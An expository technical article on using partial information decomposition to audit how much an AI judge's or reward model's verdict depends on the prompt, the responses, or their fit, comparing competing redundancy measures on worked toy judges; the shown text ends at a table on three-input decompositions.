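# Partial information decomposition for auditing which inputs drive an AI evaluator's judgment

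## Judges, their inputs and the four kinds of information

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method from information theory that splits the information two or more variables carry about an outcome into parts: what each variable would supply by itself, what only one of them supplies, and what is available only from the variables together. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced PID as a general tool and suggested uses in neuroscience, genetics and machine learning. PID can be used to study AI systems that grade text. Such a system receives a prompt and one or more responses and returns a verdict. An auditor may want to know how much of that verdict comes from the responses alone and how much from the way they fit the prompt.

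### Reward models and language models as judges

One of the two common kinds of AI judge is the reward model. To build one, engineers usually take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that reads a prompt and response together and outputs a single number, the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a size range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is named after the training procedure in which a second language model then learns to produce responses that earn high rewards. A flaw in the reward model can therefore pass into the second model.

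The other kind of judge is an ordinary language model given written instructions to evaluate. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three formats: scoring one response, choosing between two, and ranking a list. An influential template for the two-response format comes from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge reads the user's question and two answers, writes a short explanation, and ends with a letter for the better answer or for a tie. The template also includes an instruction to disregard the order and length of the answers. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists both as documented sources of bias in language-model judges, which tend to favour the first answer and to rate longer answers higher regardless of quality.

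X is the prompt, Y is the response pair in the order the judge sees it, and V is the verdict, here "first" or "second". The judge receives both X and Y, but nothing in the design forces it to use both. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that a reward model can do well on its training objective while ignoring prompts altogether. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question from the input generally changed the reward less than other deletions did. Neither observation measures how much a verdict depends on the prompt. Measuring that first requires a precise account of how rewards become verdicts.

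### From reward gap to preference

Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry rule, an old statistical model of contests between two items. Each item has a positive strength, and the first item wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If the strength is the exponential of a reward, so that p₁ = e^(r₁) and p₂ = e^(r₂), then dividing top and bottom by e^(r₁) gives

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂).

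The symbol σ denotes the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Its argument, r₁ − r₂, is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the gap, so a gap of 3 becomes −3 and the probability falls from about 95% to about 5%.

Training uses the same formula. For each prompt in the data, a person or another model has chosen one response over another, and training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability that the formula gives to the chosen response. That probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. Suppose a reward model gives two extra points to every response to a coding question. The prompt then affects the rewards a great deal, but the bonus cancels in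 the gap and changes no preference between two responses. An auditor of preferences and an auditor of absolute scores can therefore reach different answers about the same model, and both can be right.

There are two ways to turn the rule's probability into a verdict. One can always take the response with the higher reward, or one can draw the verdict at random with the stated probability, as Mao and colleagues do when they treat the preference label as the toss of a biased coin. With random draws, some of the variation in V is noise that neither the prompt nor the responses can account for.

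### Entropy and information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, build it up from single events: an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rarer events carry more. Entropy is the average over all outcomes,

H(V) = Σ p(v) log₂(1/p(v)).

A verdict has an entropy of 1 bit if it is "first" and "second" equally often, 0.47 bits if it is "first" nine times in ten, and 0 bits if it never varies.

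Conditional entropy, H(V|Y), is the average uncertainty about V that remains after someone has seen Y. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

I(Y;V) = H(V) − H(V|Y).

For example, if a judge sees the longer response first in half of its comparisons and picks the longer response in 90% of them, its verdict has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing which response is longer reduces that to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between this input and the verdict is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, so it detects every form of dependence, whereas a correlation coefficient detects mainly linear dependence.

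Conditional mutual information asks the same of X when the observer already knows Y:

I(X;V|Y) = H(V|Y) − H(V|X,Y).

Knowing one variable can increase or decrease the information that another adds about a target. For example, let V record whether two fair coins match. The first coin alone carries no information about V, but it carries the full 1 bit for someone who has already seen the second coin. If Y is an exact copy of X, then X adds no information once Y is known, however much it carried before.

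### The four parts

Wibral and colleagues ask five questions about two neurons and a stimulus that also apply to a verdict and its two sources, the prompt and the response pair. How much information does one source carry about the verdict? How much do both carry jointly? How much is available only from both together, how much only from one particular source, and how much from either? Ordinary mutual information answers the first two questions. Classical information theory lacks the quantities needed to answer the other three, and Williams and Beer set out to supply them.

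In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) imagine sending an encrypted letter and, separately, a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Information that neither letter reveals alone but both reveal together, like the message here, is called synergistic information, or synergy. If both letters contain the same unencrypted message, the information is redundant, and the recipient can lose either letter and still have the message. Unique information appears in only one of the letters.

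A judge that passes or fails a single response can illustrate the four kinds of information. If it fails every exchange in French, the information is redundant, because the language shows in both the prompt and the response, and either one predicts the failure. If it passes any response with bullet points, and the prompts give no clue to the formatting, the response has unique information about the verdict. The prompt has unique information if the judge is more lenient on requests with some label that leaves no trace in the response. Synergy arises when the judge checks whether the response does what the prompt asked, and neither text alone predicts the verdict.

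The bookkeeping that ties these parts to measurable quantities takes three lines. With Red for the redundant part, Unq(X) and Unq(Y) for the unique parts and Syn for the synergy,

I(X,Y;V) = Red + Unq(X) + Unq(Y) + Syn

I(X;V) = Red + Unq(X)

I(Y;V) = Red + Unq(Y).

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which an auditor can estimate from data. A fourth relation follows from them. By the chain rule, the joint information equals the information in Y plus whatever X adds to someone who knows Y, so I(X;V|Y) = I(X,Y;V) − I(Y;V), and subtracting the third line from the first leaves

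I(X;V|Y) = Unq(X) + Syn.

This is how much the prompt helps predict the verdict once the responses are known. It combines the prompt's own effect with the effect of how well the prompt and responses fit together.

The decomposition also depends on which variable is the outcome, and in an audit the outcome is always the verdict. Williams and Beer note that the synergy of two sources about a third variable generally changes if that variable swaps roles with one of the sources.

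### Why subtraction is not enough

Before 2010, researchers who wanted to detect redundancy or synergy mostly used a single number, co-information, which is the information X carries about V minus the information it carries once Y is known. The equations above show what it contains:

I(X;V) − I(X;V|Y) = Red − Syn.

A positive difference indicates redundancy and a negative one synergy, though Williams and Beer use the opposite sign and the older name, interaction information. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues note in *Quantifying unique information* (2013) that the difference is widely used in neuroscience to measure synergy. A system can have plenty of both redundancy and synergy, in which case they cancel, but according to *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016), reading the difference this way led people to treat the two as mutually exclusive. Williams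 and Beer give a small distribution with half a bit of each, by their own measure of redundancy, for which the difference is exactly zero, as it is for a judge that tosses a coin.

Two invented graders show that the problem extends beyond one badly chosen summary. Each returns two yes-or-no marks. Grader A's first mark records whether the exchange is in French or English, which is clear from either the prompt or the response. Its second mark records whether the response has the length the prompt asked for. Grader B's first mark records only whether the prompt asks for a long answer, and its second only whether the response is long. The language, the requested length and the response length are independent, and each has two equally likely values. For both graders, the prompt carries 1 bit about the marks, the response carries 1 bit, and the two together carry 2 bits. Co-information is therefore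 zero in both cases, and any other summary of these three numbers would also be the same for both graders. Yet in the ordinary sense of the words, Grader A has one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, while Grader B has neither and draws one unique bit from each source.

All three mutual informations are the same for these two graders, so no combination of them can tell the graders apart. They give three equations for four unknown parts, which leaves one number free, and fixing any one part determines the rest. If no part may be negative, the redundant part is at most the smaller of I(X;V) and I(Y;V), and at least I(X;V) + I(Y;V) − I(X,Y;V), or zero if that is negative. For both graders, this allows any value from 0 to 1 bit, so the bounds don't distinguish them either.

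The equations alone don't determine the four parts, so someone has to define redundant, unique or synergistic information separately. Williams and Beer proposed a definition, but others soon criticized it. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since then, with no consensus on which is best. The framework has held up better than its first measure, and recent work such as *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) still uses the same four parts and equations.

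### Two judges and four cases

For some simple judges, the equations determine all four parts without any such definition, again provided that no part is negative. For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether a prompt asks for a long or a short answer. One of the two available responses is longer, but they are otherwise equally good. A second, independent coin decides whether the longer response comes first or second. X is the requested length, and Y is the position of the longer response.

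The length judge always prefers the longer response, while the prompt-following judge prefers the longer one when the prompt asks for a long answer and the shorter one when it asks for a short answer.

| Prompt asks for | Longer response comes | Length judge prefers | Prompt-following judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| long answer | first | first | first |
| long answer | second | second | second |
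| short answer | first | first | second |
| short answer | second | second | first |

Each judge picks "first" in two of the four equally likely cases, so each verdict has 1 bit of entropy. The position of the longer response fully determines the length judge's verdict, so I(Y;V) is 1 bit. The request has no effect on the verdict, so I(X;V) is 0. I(X;V) is the sum of the redundant information and the request's unique information, so both must be 0. The whole bit is therefore unique to the response pair. The joint information is also 1 bit, so the synergy is 0.

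The prompt-following judge computes an exclusive-or (XOR), a logical operation on two binary inputs whose output depends only on whether the inputs differ. Knowing only that the prompt asks for a short answer leaves "first" and "second" equally likely, and so does knowing only that the longer response comes first. I(X;V) and I(Y;V) are therefore both 0, so there is no redundant or unique information. Together the two inputs determine the verdict, so the full bit is synergy. XOR is the standard example of pure synergy, used by Williams and Beer and by Bertschinger and colleagues.

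Random noise in the verdict changes how much information the inputs provide about it, but not which kind. Suppose each judge is a reward model that scores its preferred response 3 points higher than the other, and the verdict is drawn at random under the Bradley-Terry rule. The less favoured response then wins about 5% of the time, which leaves 0.28 bits of the verdict unexplained. The length judge has 0.72 bits of response-unique information, and the prompt-following judge has 0.72 bits of synergy.

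The second coin randomizes the order because, if the longer response always came first, a preference for length would be indistinguishable from a preference for the first position. The length judge's verdict would also be constant, leaving no entropy to decompose. A judge that always answers "first" has a constant verdict even when the order is random, so all four of its parts are 0. The decomposition therefore cannot detect this extreme form of position bias, and an auditor has to look for it separately, for instance by checking how often each position wins.

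The length judge exaggerates a real fault. People often prefer fuller answers, which have more words, so length becomes one of the biases in the data used to train reward models, as *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* explains. An audit can miss this fault. The two judges agree every time in the top half of the table, so an auditor who tried only prompts that ask for long answers would find no difference between them. Real audits are harder still because prompts and responses are long texts instead of coins, a judge may follow the prompt in some cases and favor length in others, and most collected responses appear only with the prompt they were written for. Can the decomposition still tell such judges apart in practice?

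## Competing definitions of redundant and unique information

The equations leave one number undetermined. Most proposals for fixing it define redundancy, and a few define unique information. The remaining quantities then follow from the equations. The proposals often give different results, and two small examples show where.

The first example is the two-bit copy, in which the target repeats two independent bits. Grader B fits this example because its two marks record the requested length and the response length. Intuitively, each source provides one bit of unique information.

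The other example is a judge that passes an item only if the request is permitted and the response is sound. Each condition holds for half of the items, independently of the other. This AND judge passes a quarter of the items, so its verdict has 0.811 bits of entropy. The two conditions together determine the verdict. If the request is not permitted, the item fails. If it is permitted, the item is equally likely to pass or fail. Learning whether the request is permitted therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so I(X;V) is 0.311 bits, and I(Y;V) is the same by symmetry. Intuition is less helpful for determining the redundancy of this judge. Griffith and Ho (2014), in *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable*, report that researchers agree only that it is between 0 and 0.311 bits.

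If R is the redundancy in bits, the equations imply that each input to the two-bit copy has 1 − R bits of unique information and that the synergy is R bits. For the AND judge, each input has 0.311 − R bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.189 + R bits.

### The smaller of two contributions

Williams and Beer defined redundancy by asking how much each source contributes to each possible verdict. The specific information that the prompt carries about one verdict v is

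I(X;V=v) = Σₓ p(x|v) log₂[p(x|v)/p(x)],

and its average over verdicts is the ordinary mutual information. Their redundancy takes the smaller contribution for each verdict and averages those:

Red = Σᵥ p(v) min{I(X;V=v), I(Y;V=v)}.

The idea is that both sources supply at least as much information as the less informative one. For the AND judge, the two contributions are always equal, so the redundancy is the full 0.311 bits. For the two-bit copy, each source contributes 1 bit to every pair of marks, so the formula gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

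Harder and colleagues objected that the two sources in the two-bit copy supply the same amount of information but not the same information. Grader A, whose marks record the language of the exchange and whether the response has the requested length, also gets 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy from this formula. An audit using this measure would therefore produce identical decompositions for the two graders whose difference showed that a definition was needed. Barrett's popular simplification, which sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X;V) and I(Y;V), has the same flaw.

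Harder and colleagues proposed the identity property as a remedy, which requires the redundancy to equal the mutual information between the sources when the target is a copy of both. Ince later proposed a weaker version, which requires only that independent sources have no redundancy about their copy. Not everyone accepts even this version. Liardi and colleagues explain that renaming Grader B's four possible pairs of marks A, B, C and D changes no probabilities. But the new names don't show that the target consists of two separate marks, so it is less obvious that the sources have nothing in common. The dispute is partly about whether a measure should depend only on probabilities or also on what the outcomes mean.

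### What a source is good for

Bertschinger and colleagues based their definition of unique information on how information is used. They argued that if one source has unique information about the verdict, then in some situation a person who sees that source must do better than a person who sees only the other. They formalized these situations as decision problems, each consisting of the probabilities of the verdicts, a set of actions, and a reward for every combination of action and verdict. The prompt has unique information if, in at least one decision problem, the best strategy based on the prompt earns a higher average reward than the best strategy based on the response.

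Two people could bet on the AND judge's verdicts, one seeing only whether the request is permitted and the other seeing only whether the response is sound. For each of them, the verdict is certain to be a fail if the answer is no, and a pass and a fail are equally likely if it is yes. They would do equally well at any bet on the verdict, so neither source has unique information, and the 0.311 bits that each carries must be redundant.

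This test gives a yes or a no, not a number of bits. To get a number, Bertschinger and colleagues noted that the answer depends only on how each source separately relates to the verdict, and they assumed that the same should hold for the amount. They then considered every joint distribution Q that keeps the actual relationship between X and V and the actual relationship between Y and V, but may change how X and Y go together. Their definitions are

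Unq(X) = min_Q I_Q(X;V|Y)

Red = max_Q [I_Q(X;V) − I_Q(X;V|Y)]

Syn = I(X,Y;V) − min_Q I_Q(X,Y;V).

A single Q solves all three problems. This definition is usually called the BROJA measure, after its authors' initials, although Griffith and Koch arrived at it independently.

In the two-bit copy, the marks reveal both sources, so the only Q that preserves the two relationships is the original distribution. Each source therefore has 1 unique bit, which is the intuitive result.

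Q can vary more for the AND judge. The Q that solves the problem describes an imaginary "matched judge", for which requests are permitted exactly when the responses are sound, and which passes a random half of the items that meet both conditions. A bad finding from either source still means certain failure and a good finding still means even odds of passing, so each source relates to the verdict as before. But once someone has seen one source, the other now adds no information about the verdict. The joint information drops from 0.811 to 0.311 bits, and this 0.5-bit drop is the synergy.

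Bertschinger and colleagues also proved that BROJA's parts bound those of any other decomposition that is continuous, has no negative parts, and makes the same assumption about what unique information depends on. Any such decomposition gives at least as much redundancy and synergy as BROJA, and at most as much unique information. BROJA is also the only one of these decompositions under which knowing how each source separately relates to the verdict is never enough to prove that synergy is present.

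The main criticism of BROJA, which Liardi and colleagues trace through several papers, is that it inflates the correlation between the sources and so overestimates redundancy. The AND judge illustrates this criticism too, because its two sources are independent, yet BROJA evaluates their redundancy under a distribution in which they are identical.

How much this matters depends on what redundancy is meant to capture. Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach*, distinguish redundancy that comes from correlated sources from redundancy that comes from the way the output is produced. The AND judge has only the second kind, usually called mechanistic redundancy. A forbidden request and an unsound response are different facts, but they give the same information about the verdict. I think BROJA's 0.311 bits is a sensible answer to what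 an observer could predict, but a misleading one to whether the judge uses the same feature from both texts.

Two other objections are harder to answer. The first is that discarding detail from the target can create redundancy. Suppose a grader reports separately whether the request is permitted and whether the response is sound. This is another two-bit copy, so its BROJA redundancy is zero. The AND verdict can be calculated from those two marks, yet the BROJA redundancy about it is 0.311 bits. The second objection comes from Ince, who showed that the assumption about source-verdict relationships fails in some games with a broader structure than the single-person decision problems that motivated it.

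### Something both sources contain

A stricter approach counts information as redundant only if one could compute it from either source. It builds on a quantity called Gács-Körner common information, which is the largest entropy of any variable that is both a function of X and a function of Y. The corresponding redundancy is

Red = max I(Q;V), over all Q with H(Q|X) = 0 and H(Q|Y) = 0.

Under the two conditions, either source alone determines Q. For a judge that fails every exchange in French, Q is the language of the exchange. The AND judge's sources are independent, so the only function they have in common is a constant, and the redundancy is 0. Each source then has 0.311 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.189 bits. Under BROJA, neither source has unique information for this judge.

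This definition avoids the charge of inventing correlations, but it is extremely sensitive to rare exceptions, and real text is full of them. Griffith and Ho give an example that is easy to adapt to a judge. Suppose the verdict depends only on whether the prompt is in French or English, with half of the prompts in each language. Responses are in the language of the prompt, except that one exchange in a thousand has an English prompt and a French response. The prompt carries 1 bit about the verdict and the response 0.99 bits, all of which the prompt also supplies, so the redundancy should be 0.99 bits. But because of the exception, only constant functions of the prompt always match a function of the response. The measured redundancy therefore falls to 0, the two unique parts are 1 and 0.99 bits, and the synergy has to be −0.99 bits for the parts to add up to the total of 1 bit.

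Griffith and Ho therefore relaxed the conditions. In their version someone generates Q from the verdict, possibly with added noise, and Q must tell a person who already knows either source nothing more about the verdict:

I(Q,X;V) = I(X;V) and I(Q,Y;V) = I(Y;V).

This restores the 0.99 bits in the language example. The AND judge still gets 0, because the verdict remains uncertain when the request is permitted, and any Q that distinguished a pass from a failure would add information in that case.

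Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, loosens the idea further by using the Blackwell order, which ranks sources by their usefulness. A variable Q ranks no higher than X if one can reproduce its relationship to the verdict by adding noise to X. In symbols, there is some rule k(q|x) for turning values of X into values of Q such that

p(q|v) = Σₓ k(q|x) p(x|v).

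The statistician David Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when a person with X can do at least as well as a person with Q in every decision problem. Kolchinsky then defines redundancy as

Red = max I(Q;V), over all Q that rank no higher than X and no higher than Y.

The definition is analogous to the intersection of two sets, which is the largest set contained in both. In the AND judge, the two sources are equally useful, so Q can have the same relationship to the verdict as either of them, and the redundancy is 0.311 bits. In the two-bit copy, nothing informative ranks below both sources, so the redundancy is 0.

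Kolchinsky's redundancy gives a negative synergy after a small change to Grader B. *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information* (Gomes and Figueiredo, 2024) removes one of the four combinations from a two-bit copy and makes the remaining three equally likely. For Grader B, this could mean that no prompt that asks for a long answer ever receives one. Each source now carries 0.918 bits about the marks, and both together carry 1.585. Kolchinsky's redundancy is still 0, so each source has 0.918 bits of unique information and the synergy is −0.25 bits. BROJA avoids this by assigning 0.25 bits of redundancy, which is the mutual information between the sources, and leaves the synergy at 0.

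Kolchinsky gives up one of the equations. He defines the information available from at least one source separately, as the smallest I(Q;V) among variables Q that rank at least as high as both sources, and defines synergy as the total minus that amount. Any variable that ranks at least as high as both of the altered Grader B's sources must determine both marks, so it carries the full 1.585 bits and the synergy is 0. The drawback is that the parts no longer add up in the usual way. Unique information can now be derived either from redundancy or from the information available from at least one source, and an auditor has to state which version a report uses.

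### Models with fewer relationships

James and colleagues defined unique information by building simplified models of the data. Each model keeps certain relationships between pairs of variables and is otherwise as random as possible, in the sense of having the highest entropy. They then ask how much the information about the target grows when the relationship between one source and the target enters the model, and take the smallest growth they find. For two sources this reduces to

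Unq(X) = min{I₁(X;V|Y), I₂(X;V|Y)}.

Subscript 1 refers to the model that keeps only the two source-verdict relationships, and subscript 2 refers to the model that also keeps the relationship between the sources.

For the AND judge, the constraints fully determine model 2, which reproduces the judge exactly and gives 0.5 bits of unique information. In model 1, the two sources are independent once the verdict is known. A third of failed items have a permitted request and a third have a sound response, so a ninth of failures in the model have both. The two findings agree on two thirds of all items in this model, so their mutual information is 0.082 bits. The unique part in model 1 is 0.311 − 0.082, or 0.230 bits before rounding, which is the smaller of the two models' values. The dependency-constraint measure therefore gives the AND judge 0.082 bits of redundancy, 0.230 unique bits per source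 and 0.270 bits of synergy.

This measure falls between BROJA and the common-variable measure, and it involves much less invented correlation than the matched judge. However, it assigns unique information to two sources that are equally useful for every bet, so it can't be interpreted straightforwardly in terms of decisions.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2024), in *Explicit Formula for Partial Information Decomposition*, use something very close to model 1 but reach it by another route. They replace the prompt X with a stand-in X′ defined by

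P(X′=x, V=v | Y=y) = P(X=x | V=v) P(V=v | Y=y).

The stand-in X′ has the same relationship to the verdict V as the real prompt, but it is connected to the response Y only through the verdict. The unique information of the prompt is I(X′;V|Y), and the redundancy is I(X′;Y). Unlike BROJA, this definition needs no search over distributions. Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a system for reasoning about interventions, inspired the definition, but the formula uses only observed probabilities, so an auditor can compute it without intervening on the judge.

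For the AND judge, the stand-in produces the same distribution as model 1, so the two measures give the same values. They differ for the matched judge, whose sources are identical. The formula depends only on how each source relates to the verdict, and those relationships are the same for both judges. So it again gives each source 0.230 bits of unique information, even though each is a copy of the other. The matched judge's total is only 0.311 bits, so the synergy has to be −0.230 bits. The dependency-constraint measure avoids this result because model 2 keeps the sources identical, which makes the unique information 0.

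Lyu and colleagues prove that their synergy is never negative when the two sources fully determine the target. This guarantee does not cover the matched judge, because it passes good items at random, or reward-model verdicts drawn at random under the Bradley-Terry rule. Lyu and colleagues also state that their formula satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms, but for two sources they only require that redundancy not exceed either source's mutual information with the target. Liardi and colleagues test a fuller version of the relevant axiom, which says that a source adds no unique information if another source determines it. They regard the failure for identical sources as a major shortcoming, and I agree for text, where a prompt and its response often repeat each other.

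### Redundancy one item at a time

The remaining definitions begin with single items, not averages. The pointwise information that a prompt x carries about the verdict v is

i(x;v) = log₂[p(v|x)/p(v)].

Pointwise mutual information is negative if seeing the prompt makes the actual verdict less likely. For example, the AND judge fails three quarters of all items but only half of those with a permitted request. If an item has a permitted request but fails because the response is unsound, the prompt provides −0.585 bits of information about the verdict. Researchers call this misinformation. Mutual information doesn't reveal these cases because it is an average over all items and is never negative.

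Ince's measure, common change in surprisal, counts the overlap

c = i(x;v) + i(y;v) − i(x,y;v)

for each item, but only if all four quantities in this equation have the same sign. Redundancy is the average of what remains. Ince applies the formula to the highest-entropy distribution that keeps all three pairwise relationships, which for the AND judge is just the judge itself. When both the request and the response are bad, each finding alone makes failure certain, and the overlap is 0.415 bits. When only one is bad, the two sources point in opposite directions, so nothing counts. When both are good, each contributes 1 bit and together they contribute 2, so there is no overlap. Only the quarter of items with two faults contribute, and the redundancy is 0.104 bits.

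Finn and Lizier divide pointwise information into two positive pieces. Specificity, h(x) = log₂[1/p(x)], measures how surprising the prompt is, and ambiguity, h(x|v), measures how surprising it remains once the verdict is known. They take the smaller value of each across the two sources:

Red = Σ p(x,y,v) [min{h(x), h(y)} − min{h(x|v), h(y|v)}].

The AND judge's redundancy is then 0.561 bits, which is more than either source carries in total, so each unique part has to be −0.25 bits. That value comes entirely from the quarter of items in which the source was in order but the item failed because of the other source. A negative unique part can thus be read as describing how often a source misleads on its own. This is worth knowing about a judge's inputs, but it is not an amount of information that anyone could use.

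Makkeh and colleagues proposed the shared-exclusions measure, which has a simpler reading. Suppose someone learns only that the prompt is x or the response is y, or both, without learning which. This rules out exactly the possibilities that both sources would rule out. Redundancy is the average information this weaker statement gives about the verdict:

Red = Σ p(x,y,v) log₂[P(v | X=x or Y=y)/P(v)].

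In the two-bit copy, the statement eliminates one of the four equally likely pairs of marks. This raises the probability of the true pair from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.415 bits. For the AND judge, the statement provides 0.415 bits if the two findings agree and −0.170 bits if they disagree, an average of 0.123 bits.

The result is stranger for the prompt-following judge, whose verdict is the exclusive-or of the requested length and the position of the longer response. The weaker statement leaves three cases, only one of which has the observed verdict. The probability of that verdict falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is −0.585 bits. Each source then has 0.585 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.415 bits, although neither source alone carries any information about the verdict. The earlier conclusion that this judge is purely synergistic relied on the condition that no part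 be negative, which the pointwise measures drop.

### Comparing the results

The table gives the results for the two graders and the AND judge, in bits.

| Definition | Grader A: redundancy | Grader B: redundancy | AND judge: redundancy | AND judge: each unique part | AND judge: synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum specific information | 1 | 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |
| BROJA | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |
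| Common variable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Blackwell order | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Dependency constraints | 1 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| Do-calculus | 1 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| Common change in surprisal | 1 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| Specificity and ambiguity | 1 | 1 | 0.561 | −0.250 | 0.750 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |

Three definitions (minimum specific information, specificity and ambiguity, and shared exclusions) do not distinguish Grader A, which checks whether the response fits the prompt, from Grader B, which reports one fact about the prompt and one about the response. The last two are pointwise measures and offer a partial solution, because they split redundancy into an informative and a misinformative component. Under shared exclusions, for instance, Grader A's 0.415 bits are 1.415 minus 1, while Grader B's are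 0.415 minus 0. An auditor should report the components separately, since they can differ when the net figures are the same.

Liardi and colleagues compared 19 measures on about twenty formal properties. BROJA satisfies the most, with 16, and common change in surprisal the fewest, with 5. When they grouped the measures by shared properties, the first division separated the three pointwise measures, whose redundancy can be negative, from the other sixteen. These counts do not rank the measures, because some attractive properties are provably incompatible and a given audit may need only a few of the properties.

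Six properties seem most relevant to judges. The first two columns below concern negative parts and the case of identical sources. Continuity means that small changes in the probabilities produce small changes in the parts, which matters when an auditor estimates probabilities from a sample. Additivity means that the redundancy of two unrelated systems taken together is the sum of their separate redundancies. The Blackwell property holds if a source's unique part is zero exactly when the other source is at least as useful in every decision problem. The last column shows whether redundancy and unique information depend only on how each source separately relates to the verdict.

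| Definition | No negative parts | Identical sources have no unique part | Continuous | Additive | Blackwell property | Needs only source-verdict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum specific information | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| BROJA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Common variable | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Blackwell order | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
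| Dependency constraints | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Do-calculus | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Common change in surprisal | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Specificity and ambiguity | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Shared exclusions | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The entries follow Liardi and colleagues except for two in the last column. Liardi and colleagues list the common-variable measure as needing only the source-verdict pairs and Kolchinsky's measure as needing more, but the formulas imply the reverse. The AND judge and the matched judge have the same source-verdict pairs, yet the common-variable redundancy is 0 for one and 0.311 bits for the other. Kolchinsky's formula doesn't use the joint distribution of the sources, and Gomes and Figueiredo also class his measure with BROJA as needing only the source-verdict pairs.

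### What the bits could be used for

Mutual information has a concrete meaning as the rate at which one can send messages over a noisy channel. An auditor might reasonably want a similarly concrete meaning for each part of the decomposition. The decision problems behind BROJA and the Blackwell order characterize when unique information is zero, but they don't give a concrete meaning to a nonzero amount, such as 0.2 bits.

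James and colleagues turned to cryptography for a definition of unique information. Suppose one person sees the prompt, another sees the verdict, and an eavesdropper sees the response. The first two can talk only in public and want to agree on a key that the eavesdropper cannot work out. The rate at which they can produce such a key is a natural candidate for the prompt's unique information. Gomes and Figueiredo report that this gives a valid decomposition only if the direction runs from the target (the verdict) to the sources (the texts), as though the sources were readings of a verdict that already existed. A judge works in the opposite direction, constructing the verdict from the prompt and the responses. The key-agreement definition therefore fits the position of an auditor, who has finished verdicts and treats the texts as clues to them, better than it fits the judge's mechanism.

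*Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (Tian and Shamai, 2025) gives a quantitative meaning to BROJA's synergy. In a broadcast channel, one transmitter sends separate messages to two receivers, which each get a different noisy version of its signal. Here the verdict is the signal and the two sources are the noisy versions. If the receivers pool their versions, the transmitter can reach a rate of I(X,Y;V). If they work separately, each decodes only its own version, so their error rates cannot depend on how the two versions are jointly distributed. The combined rate therefore cannot exceed the joint information under the least favourable Q, which is the minimum in BROJA's definition.

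The difference between the two rates is the gain from cooperation. For a fixed distribution of signals, BROJA's synergy is a lower bound on that gain. Tian and Shamai show that the bound is exact when each source and the target are jointly Gaussian. It is also exact for the AND judge. Without cooperation, the limit is 0.311 bits per verdict, which the transmitter can reach by ignoring one receiver and sending everything to the other. With cooperation, the rate is 0.811 bits, so the gain is 0.5 bits, equal to the synergy.

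The definitions therefore measure different things, and an auditor can choose among them on that basis. BROJA and the Blackwell order concern what someone could achieve with one source but not the other. The common-variable measure tests whether both texts contain the same feature, while minimum specific information only compares how much information each source provides. The dependency-constraint and do-calculus measures quantify what a source adds in a model that omits some of the dependence in the data. The pointwise measures describe the information the sources gave about each verdict, including when it was misleading. To test whether a verdict depends on the response alone, I would start with BROJA, because it has no negative parts, distinguishes the two graders and changes smoothly with the data.

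An auditor can answer some questions without choosing a definition. In every row of the first table, the AND judge's synergy and the unique part for X add up to 0.5 bits, apart from rounding. This sum is I(X;V|Y), which doesn't depend on the definition and which an auditor can estimate directly.

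## Judges with several inputs or several scores

Besides the prompt and the response, a judge often receives a system prompt, a rubric that lists the grading criteria, or a reference answer. It may also return several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. An extra input matters to the decomposition only if it varies. If every item in an audit uses the same rubric, the rubric has no entropy, and the prompt and response are still enough as sources. If each prompt always comes with the same reference answer, the answer may vary across items, but it adds no information beyond the prompt. A rubric that changes independently of the prompt is a third source.

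### Eighteen parts for three inputs

Williams and Beer label each part with the smallest groups of inputs that supply it. No group in a label contains another, because the larger group would be unnecessary. Two inputs allow four labels, one for each of the familiar four parts, and three inputs allow eighteen.

| What supplies the information | Number of parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any one input | 1 | prompt, rubric or response |
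| Either of two inputs, but not the third | 3 | prompt or response |
| One input, or the other two together | 3 | response, or prompt with rubric |
| One input only | 3 | response |
| Any two inputs together | 1 | any pair |
| Either of two pairs | 3 | prompt with response, or rubric with response |
| One pair only | 3 | prompt with response |
| All three inputs together | 1 | prompt, rubric and response |

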